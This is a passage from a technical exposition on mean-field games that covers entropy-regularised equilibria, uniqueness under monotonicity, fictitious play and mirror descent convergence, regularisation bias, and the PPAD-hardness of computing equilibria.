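Entropy can make the equilibrium unique even if agents want to imitate each other, provided the temperature is high enough. Consider a game in which agents choose once between finitely many options, and $r(x,\mu)$ is the reward for option $x$ when the population's choices have distribution $\mu$. Suppose the rewards violate monotonicity by a limited amount:

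$$\sum_x\big(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\big(r(x,\mu)-r(x,\nu)\big)\le L\,\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1^2.$$

In an entropy-regularised equilibrium $\mu$ is the softmax of its own rewards, so $r(x,\mu)=\alpha\log\mu(x)$ plus a constant that is the same for all options. If $\nu$ is another equilibrium, substituting both formulas into the left side gives

$$\alpha\sum_x\big(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\big(\log\mu(x)-\log\nu(x)\big).$$

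This is $\alpha$ times the relative entropy of $\mu$ from $\nu$ plus that of $\nu$ from $\mu$. By Pinsker's inequality, each of them is at least $\tfrac12\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1^2$, so

$$\alpha\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1^2\le L\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_1^2.$$

For $\alpha>L$ this is possible only if $\mu=\nu$. The case $\alpha=L$ works as well, because Pinsker's inequality is strict for two different distributions.

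In the coordination version of the left-right game, two distributions with shares $p$ and $p'$ on the left give a sum of $2(p-p')^2$, and their $\ell_1$ distance is $2|p-p'|$. Hence $L=\tfrac12$, and there is one equilibrium for $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$. To find the equilibria at lower temperatures, let $m=2p-1$ be the lead of the left side. The softmax condition becomes

$$m=\tanh\left(\frac m{2\alpha}\right).$$

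The right side has slope $1/(2\alpha)$ at $m=0$ and is concave for $m>0$. If $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$, its graph stays below the diagonal for $m>0$, so by symmetry the only solution is $m=0$. If $\alpha<\tfrac12$, the graph starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, so there is also one positive solution and, by symmetry, one negative solution. These nonzero solutions are about ±0.53 at $\alpha=0.45$ and ±0.96 at $\alpha=0.25$. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, which acquires a preferred direction when it cools below a critical temperature.

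In the left-right game, the equilibrium equation is $m=-\tanh(m/(2\alpha))$. Its two sides have opposite signs unless $m=0$, so the even split is the only equilibrium at every temperature. Making the crowding penalty ten times as large raises the contraction threshold from ½ to 5 but doesn't affect uniqueness.

The calculation extends to games with $T$ time steps if the transitions don't depend on the population and the bound with $L$ holds at each step. The relative entropies are then between the distributions of whole paths, which are at least as far apart as the distributions at any one time. The violations of monotonicity can add up over the $T-1$ steps after the start, so the equilibrium is unique for $\alpha\ge L(T-1)$. This threshold still grows with the horizon, but only the part of the rewards that encourages imitation contributes to it.

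### The same proof in continuous time

In the continuous model, Lasry and Lions's proof compares two solutions $(v,\mu)$ and $(v',\mu')$ of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman and Fokker–Planck equations through

$$I(t)=\int\big(v(t,x)-v'(t,x)\big)\big(\mu_t(x)-\mu'_t(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Both flows start from the same distribution, so $I(0)=0$. At the end, $v$ and $v'$ are the final rewards, and monotonicity gives $I(T)\le0$. In between, the noise terms cancel and

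$$\frac{dI}{dt}=-\int(f-f')(\mu-\mu')\,dx+\int\mu\,D(\nabla v',\nabla v)\,dx+\int\mu'\,D(\nabla v,\nabla v')\,dx,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the running rewards against the two flows and

$$D(p',p)=H(p')-H(p)-\nabla H(p)\cdot(p'-p).$$

The first term is non-negative because the running reward is monotone, and the other two because the Hamiltonian $H$ is convex. So $I$ can't fall. Since it starts at 0 and ends at or below 0, it stays at 0 and all three terms vanish. If $H$ is strictly convex, $D$ is zero only when the two gradients are equal. Agents then choose the same velocities in both solutions wherever there are agents, so the flows are equal. Strict convexity of $H$ plays the same role here as the regulariser in the finite game.

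The argument leaves the value function undetermined where there are no agents. Ferreira, Gomes and Majrashi (2026), in *Weak-Strong Uniqueness for Second-Order Mean-Field Games*, point to one-dimensional games without noise in which empty regions form and uniqueness fails. Under further conditions on $H$, they show that a solution too irregular for the calculation above must equal a regular one if a regular one exists and has positive density everywhere. Numerical methods often produce such irregular solutions in the limit.

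Ferreira and colleagues also mention a separate route to uniqueness, displacement monotonicity. It compares individual agents' positions where the Lasry–Lions condition compares the densities at each point. For a reward $r(x,\mu)$ it requires

$$\mathbb E\big[\big(\nabla_xr(X,\mu)-\nabla_xr(X',\mu')\big)\cdot(X-X')\big]\le0$$

for all random positions $X$ and $X'$ with distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The penalty $\tfrac12(x-m)^2$ for being away from the average satisfies it, because the left side is minus the variance of $X-X'$. A game can therefore violate the Lasry–Lions condition and still have a reward that supports a uniqueness proof.

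### Potential games

In a potential game, the incentives of all agents come from one function $F$ of the population's distribution, with $\bar r(x,\mu)=-\partial F/\partial\mu(x)$. Assume again that transitions don't depend on the population, and define

$$U(\eta)=\sum_t\Big[F(\mu_t)-\sum_{x,a}\eta_t(x,a)\,\tilde r(x,a)\Big],\qquad \mu_t(x)=\sum_a\eta_t(x,a).$$

If the whole population shifts slightly from $\eta$ towards another occupation measure $\eta'$, then $U$ changes at the rate

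$$\sum_t\sum_{x,a}\big(\eta_t(x,a)-\eta'_t(x,a)\big)\,r(x,a,\mu_t)=J(\pi,\mu)-J(\pi',\mu).$$

This is non-negative for every $\eta'$ exactly when $\pi$ is a best response to its own flow, so the equilibria are the points that satisfy the first-order condition for minimising $U$. A convex regulariser adds its penalty to $U$, and the same equivalence holds.

$F$ is convex exactly when the rewards are monotone, because a function is convex if and only if its gradient is monotone. In that case $U$ is convex, every point that satisfies the first-order condition is a global minimum, and one can compute an equilibrium by convex optimisation. If $F$ isn't convex, an equilibrium may be only a local minimum, or no minimum at all. In the coordination version with entropy,

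$$U(p)=-\tfrac12\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)+\alpha\big(p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big).$$

The second derivative of $U$ is $\alpha/(p(1-p))-2$, which is non-negative for all $p$ exactly when $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the two lopsided equilibria are minima of $U$ and the even split is a local maximum.

The minimum of $U$ need not be good for the agents. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so we can take $U$ to be the share of cooperators. The average reward is three times this share, so the equilibrium minimises both.

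A game can be monotone without having a potential. In rock-paper-scissors with a single choice and the stakes that Eich and colleagues use, the reward for rock falls by 10 per unit increase in the share of paper players, and the reward for paper rises by 10 per unit increase in the share of rock players. A potential would require these two effects to be equal, apart from changes that affect all rewards alike. The effects cancel in the Lasry–Lions sum, which is zero for all pairs of distributions, so the game is monotone and has exactly one entropy-regularised equilibrium at every temperature.

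The convexity of $U$ is also different from the convexity of one agent's problem. In every finite game with perfectly rational agents, including the coordination version, an agent's reward against a fixed flow is linear in its own occupation measure. $U$ describes what happens when all agents change together. For games without noise, *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) therefore assumes separately that the costs are convex in the agent's own position and movement and that their dependence on the population is monotone. The penalty $\tfrac12(x-m)^2$ is convex in $x$ but does not satisfy the monotonicity condition.

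In continuous models, whether $U$ is convex depends on the choice of variables. The total effort $\int\tfrac12\mu|a|^2$ isn't jointly convex in the density $\mu$ and the velocity $a$, and the Fokker–Planck equation contains their product. Replacing the velocity with the momentum $w=\mu a$ turns the effort into $\int|w|^2/(2\mu)$, which is jointly convex in $\mu$ and $w$, and makes the equation linear. Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier introduced this change of variables in 2000 for optimal transport, and Benamou, Guillaume Carlier and Filippo Santambrogio present its use in mean-field games in a 2017 survey. Occupation measures serve the same purpose in the finite model, where policies also enter the equations through products.

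### Fictitious play

Monotonicity also makes algorithms converge where the plain iteration cycles. In fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all past flows. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* studies a version in which the rounds run continuously. Let $\bar\eta$ be the average occupation measure at algorithm time $\tau\ge1$, and $\eta^{\mathrm{BR}}$ that of a best response to the average flow. Then

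$$\frac{d\bar\eta}{d\tau}=\frac{\eta^{\mathrm{BR}}-\bar\eta}\tau.$$

Write $r$ for the rewards against the average flow and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the sum over times, states and actions. The exploitability of the average is $\mathcal E=\langle\eta^{\mathrm{BR}}-\bar\eta,\,r\rangle$. By the envelope theorem, one can hold the best response fixed when differentiating, so

$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{d\tau}=\Big\langle\eta^{\mathrm{BR}}-\bar\eta,\frac{dr}{d\tau}\Big\rangle-\Big\langle\frac{d\bar\eta}{d\tau},r\Big\rangle=\tau\Big\langle\frac{d\bar\eta}{d\tau},\frac{dr}{d\tau}\Big\rangle-\frac{\mathcal E}\tau\le-\frac{\mathcal E}\tau.$$

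The inequality is the Lasry–Lions condition for a very small change in the population. Therefore $\tau\mathcal E$ never increases, so the exploitability at time $\tau$ is at most its initial value divided by $\tau$.

In the left-right game, suppose everyone goes left at first. The best response is then to go right, so the average share on the left falls. It equals $1/\tau$ until $\tau=2$, when it reaches one half and stays there. If play happens in separate rounds, each best response still sends everyone to one side, but the average share on the left after $j$ rounds is within $1/(2j)$ of one half.

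Eich and colleagues point out that the envelope theorem strictly applies only with a regulariser, which makes the best response unique and lets it change smoothly. They prove that fictitious play with entropy converges at every positive temperature if the reward splits into two parts as above, with $\bar r$ monotone and differentiable, and the transitions do not depend on the population. The exploitability, measured in regularised reward, then falls like $1/\tau$. Their published proof has a sign error in the entropy term, but the result is correct. Because the penalty is convex, moving the average towards the response improves the average's regularised reward at a rate of at least $\mathcal E/\tau$, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

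The theorem covers only the entropy-regularised equilibrium, not the other two kinds of noisy equilibrium that Eich and colleagues compute. It doesn't cover their rock-paper-scissors and epidemic experiments either, since the transitions there depend on the population. The implemented algorithm also gives each new flow a constant weight of 0.05, but the theorem requires a weight that shrinks like $1/\tau$. The proof therefore doesn't explain why averaging worked in these games. It also doesn't explain a result in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*. In that paper's linear-quadratic game with 100 states, agents are penalised for being away from the average position and also drift towards it, which violates both of the proof's assumptions. With exact best responses, the exploitability still fell at a rate close to $1/\tau$.

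For fictitious play in separate rounds on general monotone games, *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* only conjectures a rate of $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ rounds. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) proves this rate for a class of continuous potential games by treating fictitious play as a conditional gradient method. Each step replaces $U$ by its linear approximation at the current point, minimises that approximation, and moves part of the way to the minimiser. Minimising the linear approximation means maximising reward against the current flow, so the minimiser is the best response. With steps of $2/(k+2)$, the gap between $U$ and its minimum falls like $1/k$ and the exploitability falls like $1/\sqrt k$.

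Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, extend fictitious play to agents whose only choice is when to stop, such as when to sell an asset. Entropy makes the objective strictly concave in the randomised stopping rule. They prove convergence under the Lasry–Lions condition and, using a separate algorithm, for supermodular rewards, where agents gain by imitating each other. The second result relies, like Tarski's theorem, on order rather than on an aversion to crowds.

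### Mirror descent

Fictitious play has to solve a full planning problem in every round, whereas the mirror descent algorithm of Perolat and colleagues only evaluates the current policy. Mirror descent keeps a score for each action in each state at each time. In every round it adds the action's value under the current policy, multiplied by a step size $h$, to that score, and it uses the softmax of the scores as the next policy. The step size is a setting of the algorithm, not part of the agents' preferences, so the target is still the unregularised equilibrium.

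The proof follows the distance from an equilibrium $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$, measured by

$$K=\sum_t\sum_x\mu^*_t(x)\sum_a\pi^*_t(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^*_t(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}.$$

When the rounds run continuously,

$$\frac{dK}{d\tau}=\big[J(\pi,\mu^*)-J(\pi^*,\mu^*)\big]+M(\pi,\pi^*),$$

where $M$ is the four-term sum from the uniqueness proof, now comparing the current policy with the equilibrium. The bracket is at most zero because $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$, and $M$ is at most zero because the game is monotone. Perolat and colleagues conclude that the policy converges to the set of equilibria if $M$ is negative whenever the flows differ. They give no rate.

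Without strictness, convergence can fail. In single-choice rock-paper-scissors the bracket and $M$ are both zero, so $K$ stays constant and the policy circles the equilibrium forever. Separate rounds can also overshoot. In the left-right game, if $z$ is the difference between the scores of left and right at time 0, one round changes it to

$$z-h\tanh(z/2).$$

This converges to the even split for $h\le4$. At $h=5$ the share on the left ends up alternating between about 0.86 and 0.14, unless it starts at exactly one half.

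Perolat and colleagues tested the algorithm on games far too large for most other methods. In one, a crowd leaves a 20-floor building over 10,000 time steps. Each floor has 200 by 200 positions, so there are eight billion combinations of position and time. Mirror descent reduced exploitability faster than fictitious play and needed half the memory, 0.21 terabytes instead of 0.42.

### Convergence without averaging

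Averaging policies is awkward when neural networks represent them, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Several recent results therefore concern the last iterate, the policy from the final round.

The strongest of these results comes from adding a regulariser to the game itself. With relative entropy to a fixed prior at temperature $\alpha$, Isobe and colleagues show that the distance $K$ from the regularised equilibrium satisfies $dK/d\tau\le-\alpha K$ in any monotone game with fixed transitions. Monotonicity removes $M$ as before, and the entropy penalty adds the term $-\alpha K$. In discrete rounds, each round multiplies $K$ by at most $1-\alpha h/2$ if the step size $h$ is small enough. The required $h$ may be very small because a constant in the proof grows like $e^{T/\alpha}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is weak for long games at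 low temperatures. For graphon games, where agents differ in how strongly they affect each other, *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) also proves convergence of the last iterate. Aydın and colleagues report its rate as $1/k$.

Isobe and colleagues use prior descent, Cui and Koeppl's method in which each regularised solution becomes the next prior, to reach the unregularised equilibrium. They state a convergence theorem for monotone games, without a rate, but the proof in the 2024 version has a gap. It assumes that a policy far from every equilibrium must get less reward against the equilibrium flow $\mu^*$ than an equilibrium policy does. In the left-right game, every policy gets −½ against the even split, so this assumption fails. Prior descent still converges there because $M$, a term that the proof discards, is negative. Keeping $M$ closes the gap for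 strictly monotone games, but the other monotone games need a different argument.

Aydın and colleagues avoid both regularisation and strictness by working directly with occupation measures. They use the fact that $\eta$ is an equilibrium exactly when

$$\sum_t\sum_{x,a}r(x,a,\mu_t)\big(\eta'_t(x,a)-\eta_t(x,a)\big)\le0\quad\text{for every possible }\eta'.$$

In a potential game this is the first-order condition for minimising $U$, but it characterises equilibria without a potential too. A plain gradient method, which moves $\eta$ in the direction of the rewards, can spiral away from the solution in games like rock-paper-scissors. They therefore add a pull towards the starting point $\eta^0$, called an anchor:

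$$\eta^{k+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\big[(1-\beta_k)\eta^k+\beta_k\eta^0+h_k\,r(\eta^k)\big].$$

Here $r(\eta^k)$ is the vector of rewards under the current flow. The projection returns the nearest feasible occupation measure, and solving a quadratic programme gives this measure in polynomial time. The anchor's weight $\beta_k$ falls like $1/k$ and the step size $h_k$ like $1/\sqrt k$.

For Lipschitz monotone rewards and fixed transitions, the remaining error in the equilibrium condition and the exploitability are each at most a constant divided by $\sqrt k$. If there are several equilibria, the method converges to the one closest to the starting point. In the game where crowding only hurts above 60%, starting with everyone on the left leads to a share of 0.6 on the left.

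Aydın and colleagues use the left-right game to prove that this method's rate can't be improved in general. Near the even split, the crowding penalty pushes the share back with a strength proportional to $h_k$ times its distance from one half. The anchor pulls it towards the start with a strength of about $\beta_k$. The two balance at a distance proportional to $\beta_k/h_k$, which falls like $1/\sqrt k$. Fictitious play converges faster in this game, since its average is within $1/(2k)$ of the even split after $k$ rounds.

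## Weak regularisation: bias, limits and computational hardness

Entropy regularisation can make a mean-field game easier to solve, but the solution is an equilibrium for agents who value randomness. Agents in the original game care only about the reward, so they may gain by deviating from this equilibrium. How much they can gain depends on the temperature.

### How much an agent could gain

Let $(\pi,\mu)$ be an entropy-regularised equilibrium of a finite game with $T$ time steps and $n$ actions. Write $H(\pi')$ for the expected total entropy of the choices of an agent who uses the policy $\pi'$ against $\mu$. Since $\pi$ is the regularised best response,

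$$J(\pi,\mu)+\alpha H(\pi)\ge J(\pi',\mu)+\alpha H(\pi')\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

The entropy of a single choice lies between 0 and $\log n$, so

$$J(\pi',\mu)-J(\pi,\mu)\le\alpha\big(H(\pi)-H(\pi')\big)\le\alpha T\log n.$$

The exploitability of $\pi$ in the original game is therefore at most $\alpha T\log n$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $T=10$ time steps and $n=4$ actions, the bound is about 1.39. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, this is about 14% of the largest possible total reward.

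For any other regulariser with values between $L$ and $U$, the same argument bounds the loss by $\alpha T(U-L)$. In the example, this bound is 0.375 for the squared norm. For relative entropy to a prior, the bound is $\alpha T\log(1/q_{\min})$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the prior. The argument gives no bound for the log barrier, which has no upper limit, but for a single decision the log barrier's response formula implies a loss of at most $\alpha(n-1)$.

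The entropy bound can't be improved much in long games. Suppose that, in the same example, two of the four actions at time 0 lead to a left room and two to a right room. On the left, an agent collects a total reward of 1, but three of the four actions at every later step are ruinous. On the right, every action gives zero reward. The nine remaining choices on the right are worth $0.1\times9\times\log4\approx1.25$ in entropy, so the agent goes right with probability 0.92 and loses 0.92 in expected reward. In longer games of this kind, with a suitable reward on the left, the ratio of the loss to $\alpha T\log n$ can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

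Agents who make mistakes but don't value entropy lose less. If one action is best and the other $n-1$ are all worse by $d$, a softmax choice loses on average

$$\frac{(n-1)\,d}{e^{d/\alpha}+n-1}.$$

The largest value of this expression is $\alpha c_n$, where $c_n$ solves $c\,e^{c+1}=n-1$. This maximum is about $0.28\alpha$ for two actions and $0.60\alpha$ for four, and unequal gaps don't increase it. An agent's total loss is the sum of these losses over the time steps, so the exploitability is at most $\alpha Tc_n$, or 0.60 in the example. The bound holds whether the quantal response equilibrium is based on the policy's own values or on optimal values. In the two-room game, agents go left almost every time in either equilibrium.

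### Low bias against guaranteed convergence

A small bias requires a low temperature, while the contraction theorems require a high one. Suppose the transitions don't depend on the population and the reward has Lipschitz constant $L$. The general estimates then guarantee a contraction for $\alpha>T(T-1)L$. At that temperature, the bias bound is

$$T^2(T-1)\,L\log n,$$

which is about $1{,}250\,L$ for ten steps and four actions. To guarantee an exploitability below 1, $L$ would have to be below 0.0008. But then the population hardly matters. A policy that is optimal against any flow at all, even a wrong one, has exploitability at most $4TL$, or about 0.03. In this example, the two guarantees combined are worse than what one gets by ignoring the other agents.

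In actual games, exploitability is often well below these bounds. In the lopsided left-right game, where the penalty on the right is doubled, the map stops being a contraction at $\alpha=0.75$. The equilibrium there has an exploitability of 0.10, while the bound is 1.04. At $\alpha=0.1$ the exploitability is 0.02, but plain iteration no longer finds the equilibrium.

For agents who maximise their long-run average reward, the bound is $\alpha\log n$ per step. In the network routing example of Akbaş and colleagues, it is 0.55 per step when $\alpha$ is at the contraction threshold of 0.793, while rewards in their model can differ by at most 2. Yardim and colleagues criticise convergence guarantees for stationary games in general for relying on heavy regularisation and leaving a bias that doesn't vanish.

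### Letting the temperature go to zero

Given a regularised equilibrium at each of a sequence of temperatures tending to zero, some subsequence of the equilibrium policies converges to a policy $\pi$, because the set of policies is compact. If rewards and transitions are continuous in the population's distribution, the flows along this subsequence converge to $\Psi(\pi)$, and exploitability is continuous in the policy. The exploitability at temperature $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha T\log n$, so $\pi$ has zero exploitability.

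The same bound holds for an agent who starts in any state at any time $t$, with $T-t$ in place of $T$. The limit $\pi$ is therefore optimal in every state, including those that no agent reaches, and $(\pi,\Psi(\pi))$ is an equilibrium of the original game. This gives a second proof that finite games with continuous data have an equilibrium, using Brouwer's theorem at each positive temperature and no set-valued maps.

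Cui and Koeppl prove a version for large finite populations, assuming Lipschitz rewards and transitions. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, once the temperature is low enough and the number of agents large enough, no agent in the $N$-agent game can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from the regularised equilibrium policy. The theorem gives no explicit temperature threshold, but by the bias bound, $\alpha\le\varepsilon/(2T\log n)$ keeps the mean-field part of the error to at most $\varepsilon/2$, leaving $\varepsilon/2$ for the finite-population error. They note that whether a single temperature gives both convergence and a good approximation depends on the game and the prior.

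The theorem does not guarantee that the policies converge. The coordination version of the left-right game has three regularised equilibria at every temperature below ½. A sequence that alternates between the left-heavy and right-heavy equilibria as the temperature falls has no limit, although the left-heavy and right-heavy subsequences each converge. The even split is also a limit of regularised equilibria, even though a small disturbance would upset it, so lowering the temperature does not eliminate such equilibria.

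Some equilibria, on the other hand, are never a limit. Suppose going left earns the share $p$ of the population that goes left, and going right earns 0. If everyone goes right, left earns 0 as well, so this is an equilibrium. But softmax agents satisfy

$$p=\frac1{1+e^{-p/\alpha}}\ge\tfrac12$$

at every temperature, and $p$ tends to 1 as $\alpha\to0$. A prior that favours right doesn't help. If it gives left a probability $q>0$, then $p$ is at least $q$, so left has a lead of at least $q$, and at low temperatures everyone takes it.

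### Which equilibrium the limit selects

In monotone games whose transitions don't depend on the population, the limit is unique and has a simple description. Let $(\pi_\alpha,\mu_\alpha)$ be the regularised equilibrium and $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ any equilibrium of the original game. Monotonicity gives

$$J(\pi_\alpha,\mu_\alpha)-J(\pi^*,\mu_\alpha)\le J(\pi_\alpha,\mu^*)-J(\pi^*,\mu^*)\le0,$$

where the second inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$. So $\pi_\alpha$ earns no more reward against its own flow than $\pi^*$ would. As $\pi_\alpha$ is nevertheless the regularised best response, it must have at least as much entropy, $H(\pi_\alpha)\ge H(\pi^*)$.

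Any limit is therefore an equilibrium with the highest total entropy. The equilibria of such a game form a convex set of occupation measures, and total entropy is strictly concave on this set, so only one equilibrium maximises it. The whole family of flows converges to the flow of that equilibrium.

Different regularisers can select different equilibria. In the game where crowding only hurts above 60%, any share on left between 0.4 and 0.6 is an equilibrium. Entropy selects the even split, while relative entropy to a prior of 0.8 on left selects 0.6, the equilibrium closest to the prior. A modeller who reports only the limit should therefore have a reason for the penalty that produced it.

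### Games of optimal stopping

Several recent existence proofs add entropy and then remove it, as Bayraktar and colleagues did for time-inconsistent agents. One application is optimal stopping.

A mean-field game may have no equilibrium in pure stopping rules. Suppose animals feed in a patch whose food runs out over one unit of time. An animal still there at time $t$ gains at the rate $1-t-m_t$, where $m_t$ is the share of the population still feeding. An animal that leaves cannot return and gains nothing more.

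If all animals leave at the same positive time, $m_t=1$ until then and they gain at the negative rate $-t$, so each would rather leave at once. If they all leave at once, a single animal that stays has the patch to itself and gains ½. No common leaving time is an equilibrium. But if each animal leaves at a uniformly random time, then $m_t=1-t$, the rate of gain is always zero, and every leaving time is equally good. (Animals with some private source of randomness, such as their own luck in finding food, could use it as a coin and follow a pure rule after all.)

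### A game with one major player

*Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a single major player, such as a dominant firm, whose choices affect everyone. In discrete time, the major player either controls its state or chooses when to stop, and a continuum of minor players choose when to stop. Because the minor players observe the major player's path, which may be random, the flow is a rule that gives a distribution for every path the major player might take, rather than a fixed sequence of distributions.

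When the major player's policy is fixed, the minor players' problem is linear in occupation measures, so the set of flows they can produce by responding optimally is convex. But the major player may have several best policies, and the union of the sets of flows for these policies need not be convex.

This example simplifies one by Yu and colleagues. The major player is indifferent between leaving early and leaving late. Minor players see which it does, and should leave if it left early and stay if it left late. If the major player leaves early with probability one, the equilibrium conditions don't restrict what minor players would do after a late exit, because that never happens, so "leave in either case" is an allowed response. Similarly, "stay in either case" is allowed if the major player leaves late with probability one. The average of these two responses has half the minor players leave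 in either case. It is not allowed, because whatever the major player does, half the minor players respond wrongly in a case that has positive probability.

Yu and colleagues therefore add entropy to the major player's reward and leave the minor players unregularised. The major player then has exactly one best policy, a softmax that varies continuously with the flow. When this policy is substituted, the set of responses is convex, and the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium at every positive temperature.

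They then let the temperature $\alpha$ go to zero along a convergent subsequence. An action that is worse than another by a fixed amount $d$ has probability at most about $e^{-d/\alpha}$, which vanishes, so in the limit the major player uses only optimal actions. If the major player has a continuum of actions, the entropy of its policy may grow without bound as the policy concentrates, but at most like $|\log\alpha|$. Since $\alpha|\log\alpha|$ tends to zero, the entropy bonus still disappears. As in the time-inconsistent games, this step requires the action set to have no infinitely thin spikes. The minor players' best responses and the consistency condition have closed graphs, so they carry over to the limit.

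The limit is a relaxed equilibrium of the original game, meaning that both kinds of player may randomise. The same method works when minor players control their states throughout instead of only choosing when to stop.

Entropy is a convenient way around the missing convexity, but one can also look for a fixed point in the major player's policy and the flow together. Given an old policy and an old flow, let the new policy be any that is optimal after every path against the old flow, and let the new flow come from minor players who respond to the old policy. The set of possible new policies and the set of possible new flows are both convex, so their product is too. The continuity results of Yu and colleagues imply that the graph of this map is closed, so the fixed-point theorem applies without regularisation.

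### Entropy over the time of stopping

Dianetti and colleagues study stopping in continuous time, without a major player. Each agent's state moves randomly. The running reward depends on the distribution of agents still in the game, and the final reward depends on when and where the others stopped. A randomised stopping rule is a non-decreasing process $\xi_t$ that ends at 1 and gives the probability of having stopped by time $t$. To follow this rule, an agent draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 at the start and stops when $\xi_t$ exceeds it.

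The reward is linear in $\xi$, so a pure rule is always among the best responses to a given flow. To encourage randomisation, they add

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\int_0^T\mathcal E(\xi_t)\,dt,\qquad\text{for example}\quad\mathcal E(z)=-z\log z.$$

This differs from the entropy of a choice between actions because it depends on the accumulated probability of having stopped. It is highest when that probability is $1/e$, about 37%. Since $\mathcal E$ lies between 0 and $1/e$, the exploitability of a regularised equilibrium is at most $\alpha T/e$.

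In the feeding game, the regularised equilibrium satisfies

$$t=\xi_t+\alpha(1+\log\xi_t)$$

until the end, when any animals left over leave together. At $\alpha=0.1$, 12% of them leave immediately, 47% have left by the halfway point, and 91% by just before the end. The exploitability is about 0.013, and the bound is 0.037. As $\alpha\to0$, $\xi_t$ tends to $t$, the uniformly random leaving time.

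Dianetti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every $\alpha\ge0$. The set of randomised stopping rules is convex, and compact under weak convergence. At $\alpha=0$ the best responses form a convex set because the reward is linear, and for $\alpha>0$ the best response is unique. As with a continuum of actions, entropy can only jump up in the limit, so the graph of the best-response map is still closed. Existence in the original game therefore doesn't depend on the regulariser. Dianetti and colleagues introduce entropy to support learning algorithms, which require agents to try different stopping times.

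The regularised equilibria are useful for this purpose only if they stay close to the original ones. Dianetti and colleagues point out that this closeness isn't obvious, because an equilibrium can be sensitive to small changes in a game even when each agent's optimal value is not. They prove that as $\alpha\to0$, a subsequence always converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The whole family converges if the game is monotone and every flow has a unique best response at $\alpha=0$.

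That second assumption limits the result on full convergence to games whose equilibrium is pure, because a unique best response to a linear objective must be a pure stopping rule. In the feeding game, every leaving time is a best response to the equilibrium flow, yet the whole family converges. The assumption is unnecessary, because the entropy comparison for monotone finite games also works here. It shows that the limit is the equilibrium with the highest total entropy.

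### What PPAD-complete means

Proving that equilibria exist at every temperature and converge as the temperature falls does not show how long it takes to find one. Yardim and colleagues answer that question using PPAD, a complexity class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

A puzzle named End-of-the-Line defines the class. It uses a graph whose nodes are the $2^k$ strings of $k$ bits. Two short programs give each node's next and previous nodes, if any, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. You know one node that begins a line, and have to find another node where some line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line you know has to end somewhere. You can find it by following that line, but this can take about $2^k$ steps, and nobody knows a method that is fast in general.

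A search problem belongs to PPAD if one can translate it into this puzzle in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if one can also translate the puzzle into it, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is one such problem. One proof of Brouwer's theorem divides the simplex into small cells and labels their corners according to where the function moves them. A path through the cells, which corresponds to the line in the puzzle, leads from the boundary to a cell that contains an approximate fixed point.

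Unlike NP, PPAD contains only problems that are guaranteed to have a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. Most computer scientists expect that PPAD is not equal to P, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems.

### Two time steps are enough

Yardim and colleagues consider finite games with two time steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and transitions that don't depend on the population. The rewards are Lipschitz functions built from the population shares by arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, so that an algorithm can take them as input. They prove that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, finding a policy with exploitability at most $\varepsilon/|S|$ is PPAD-complete, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

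The tolerance in the theorem, $\varepsilon/|S|$, shrinks as the number of states grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01. But one over the tolerance grows only linearly with the number of states, so unless PPAD equals P, no method runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and one over the tolerance.

They also prove hardness for rewards that are linear in the population's distribution, by disguising an ordinary two-player game as a mean-field game. Suppose the players have payoff matrices $A$ and $B$ with entries between 0 and 1. Half the population starts in one state and plays the part of the first player, and the other half plays the second. At time 0 each agent picks a strategy and moves to a state that stands for it. At time 1, an agent at the first player's strategy $i$ earns

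$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mu_1(j),$$

where $\mu_1(j)$ is the share of the population at the second player's strategy $j$. Agents in the other half earn the corresponding sum with $B$. The way each half spreads over its strategies is a mixed strategy. If the exploitability is $\delta$, neither player can gain more than $4\delta$ by changing strategy in the two-player game, so an equilibrium of one game gives an equilibrium of the other.

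In this second theorem, the tolerance is part of the input and may be extremely small. Yardim and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not rule out a method whose running time is polynomial in one over the tolerance. But Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2009 that finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-complete even when the tolerance shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of strategies. The translation changes the tolerance by at most a constant factor, so their result also rules out such a method for linear rewards.

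Monotonicity removes the difficulty in these examples. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the two halves of the population, the Lasry–Lions sum is $\Delta_1^{\top}(A+B)\Delta_2$. Monotonicity requires this sum to be non-positive for all changes, but replacing $\Delta_2$ by $-\Delta_2$ reverses its sign, so it must always be zero. This happens exactly when the two-player game is zero-sum, apart from payoffs that a player's own choice doesn't affect. Linear programming solves zero-sum games quickly. Yan and colleagues cite the hardness result as a reason to look for structural conditions of this kind, under which equilibria are easier to compute.

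### Hardness at low temperatures

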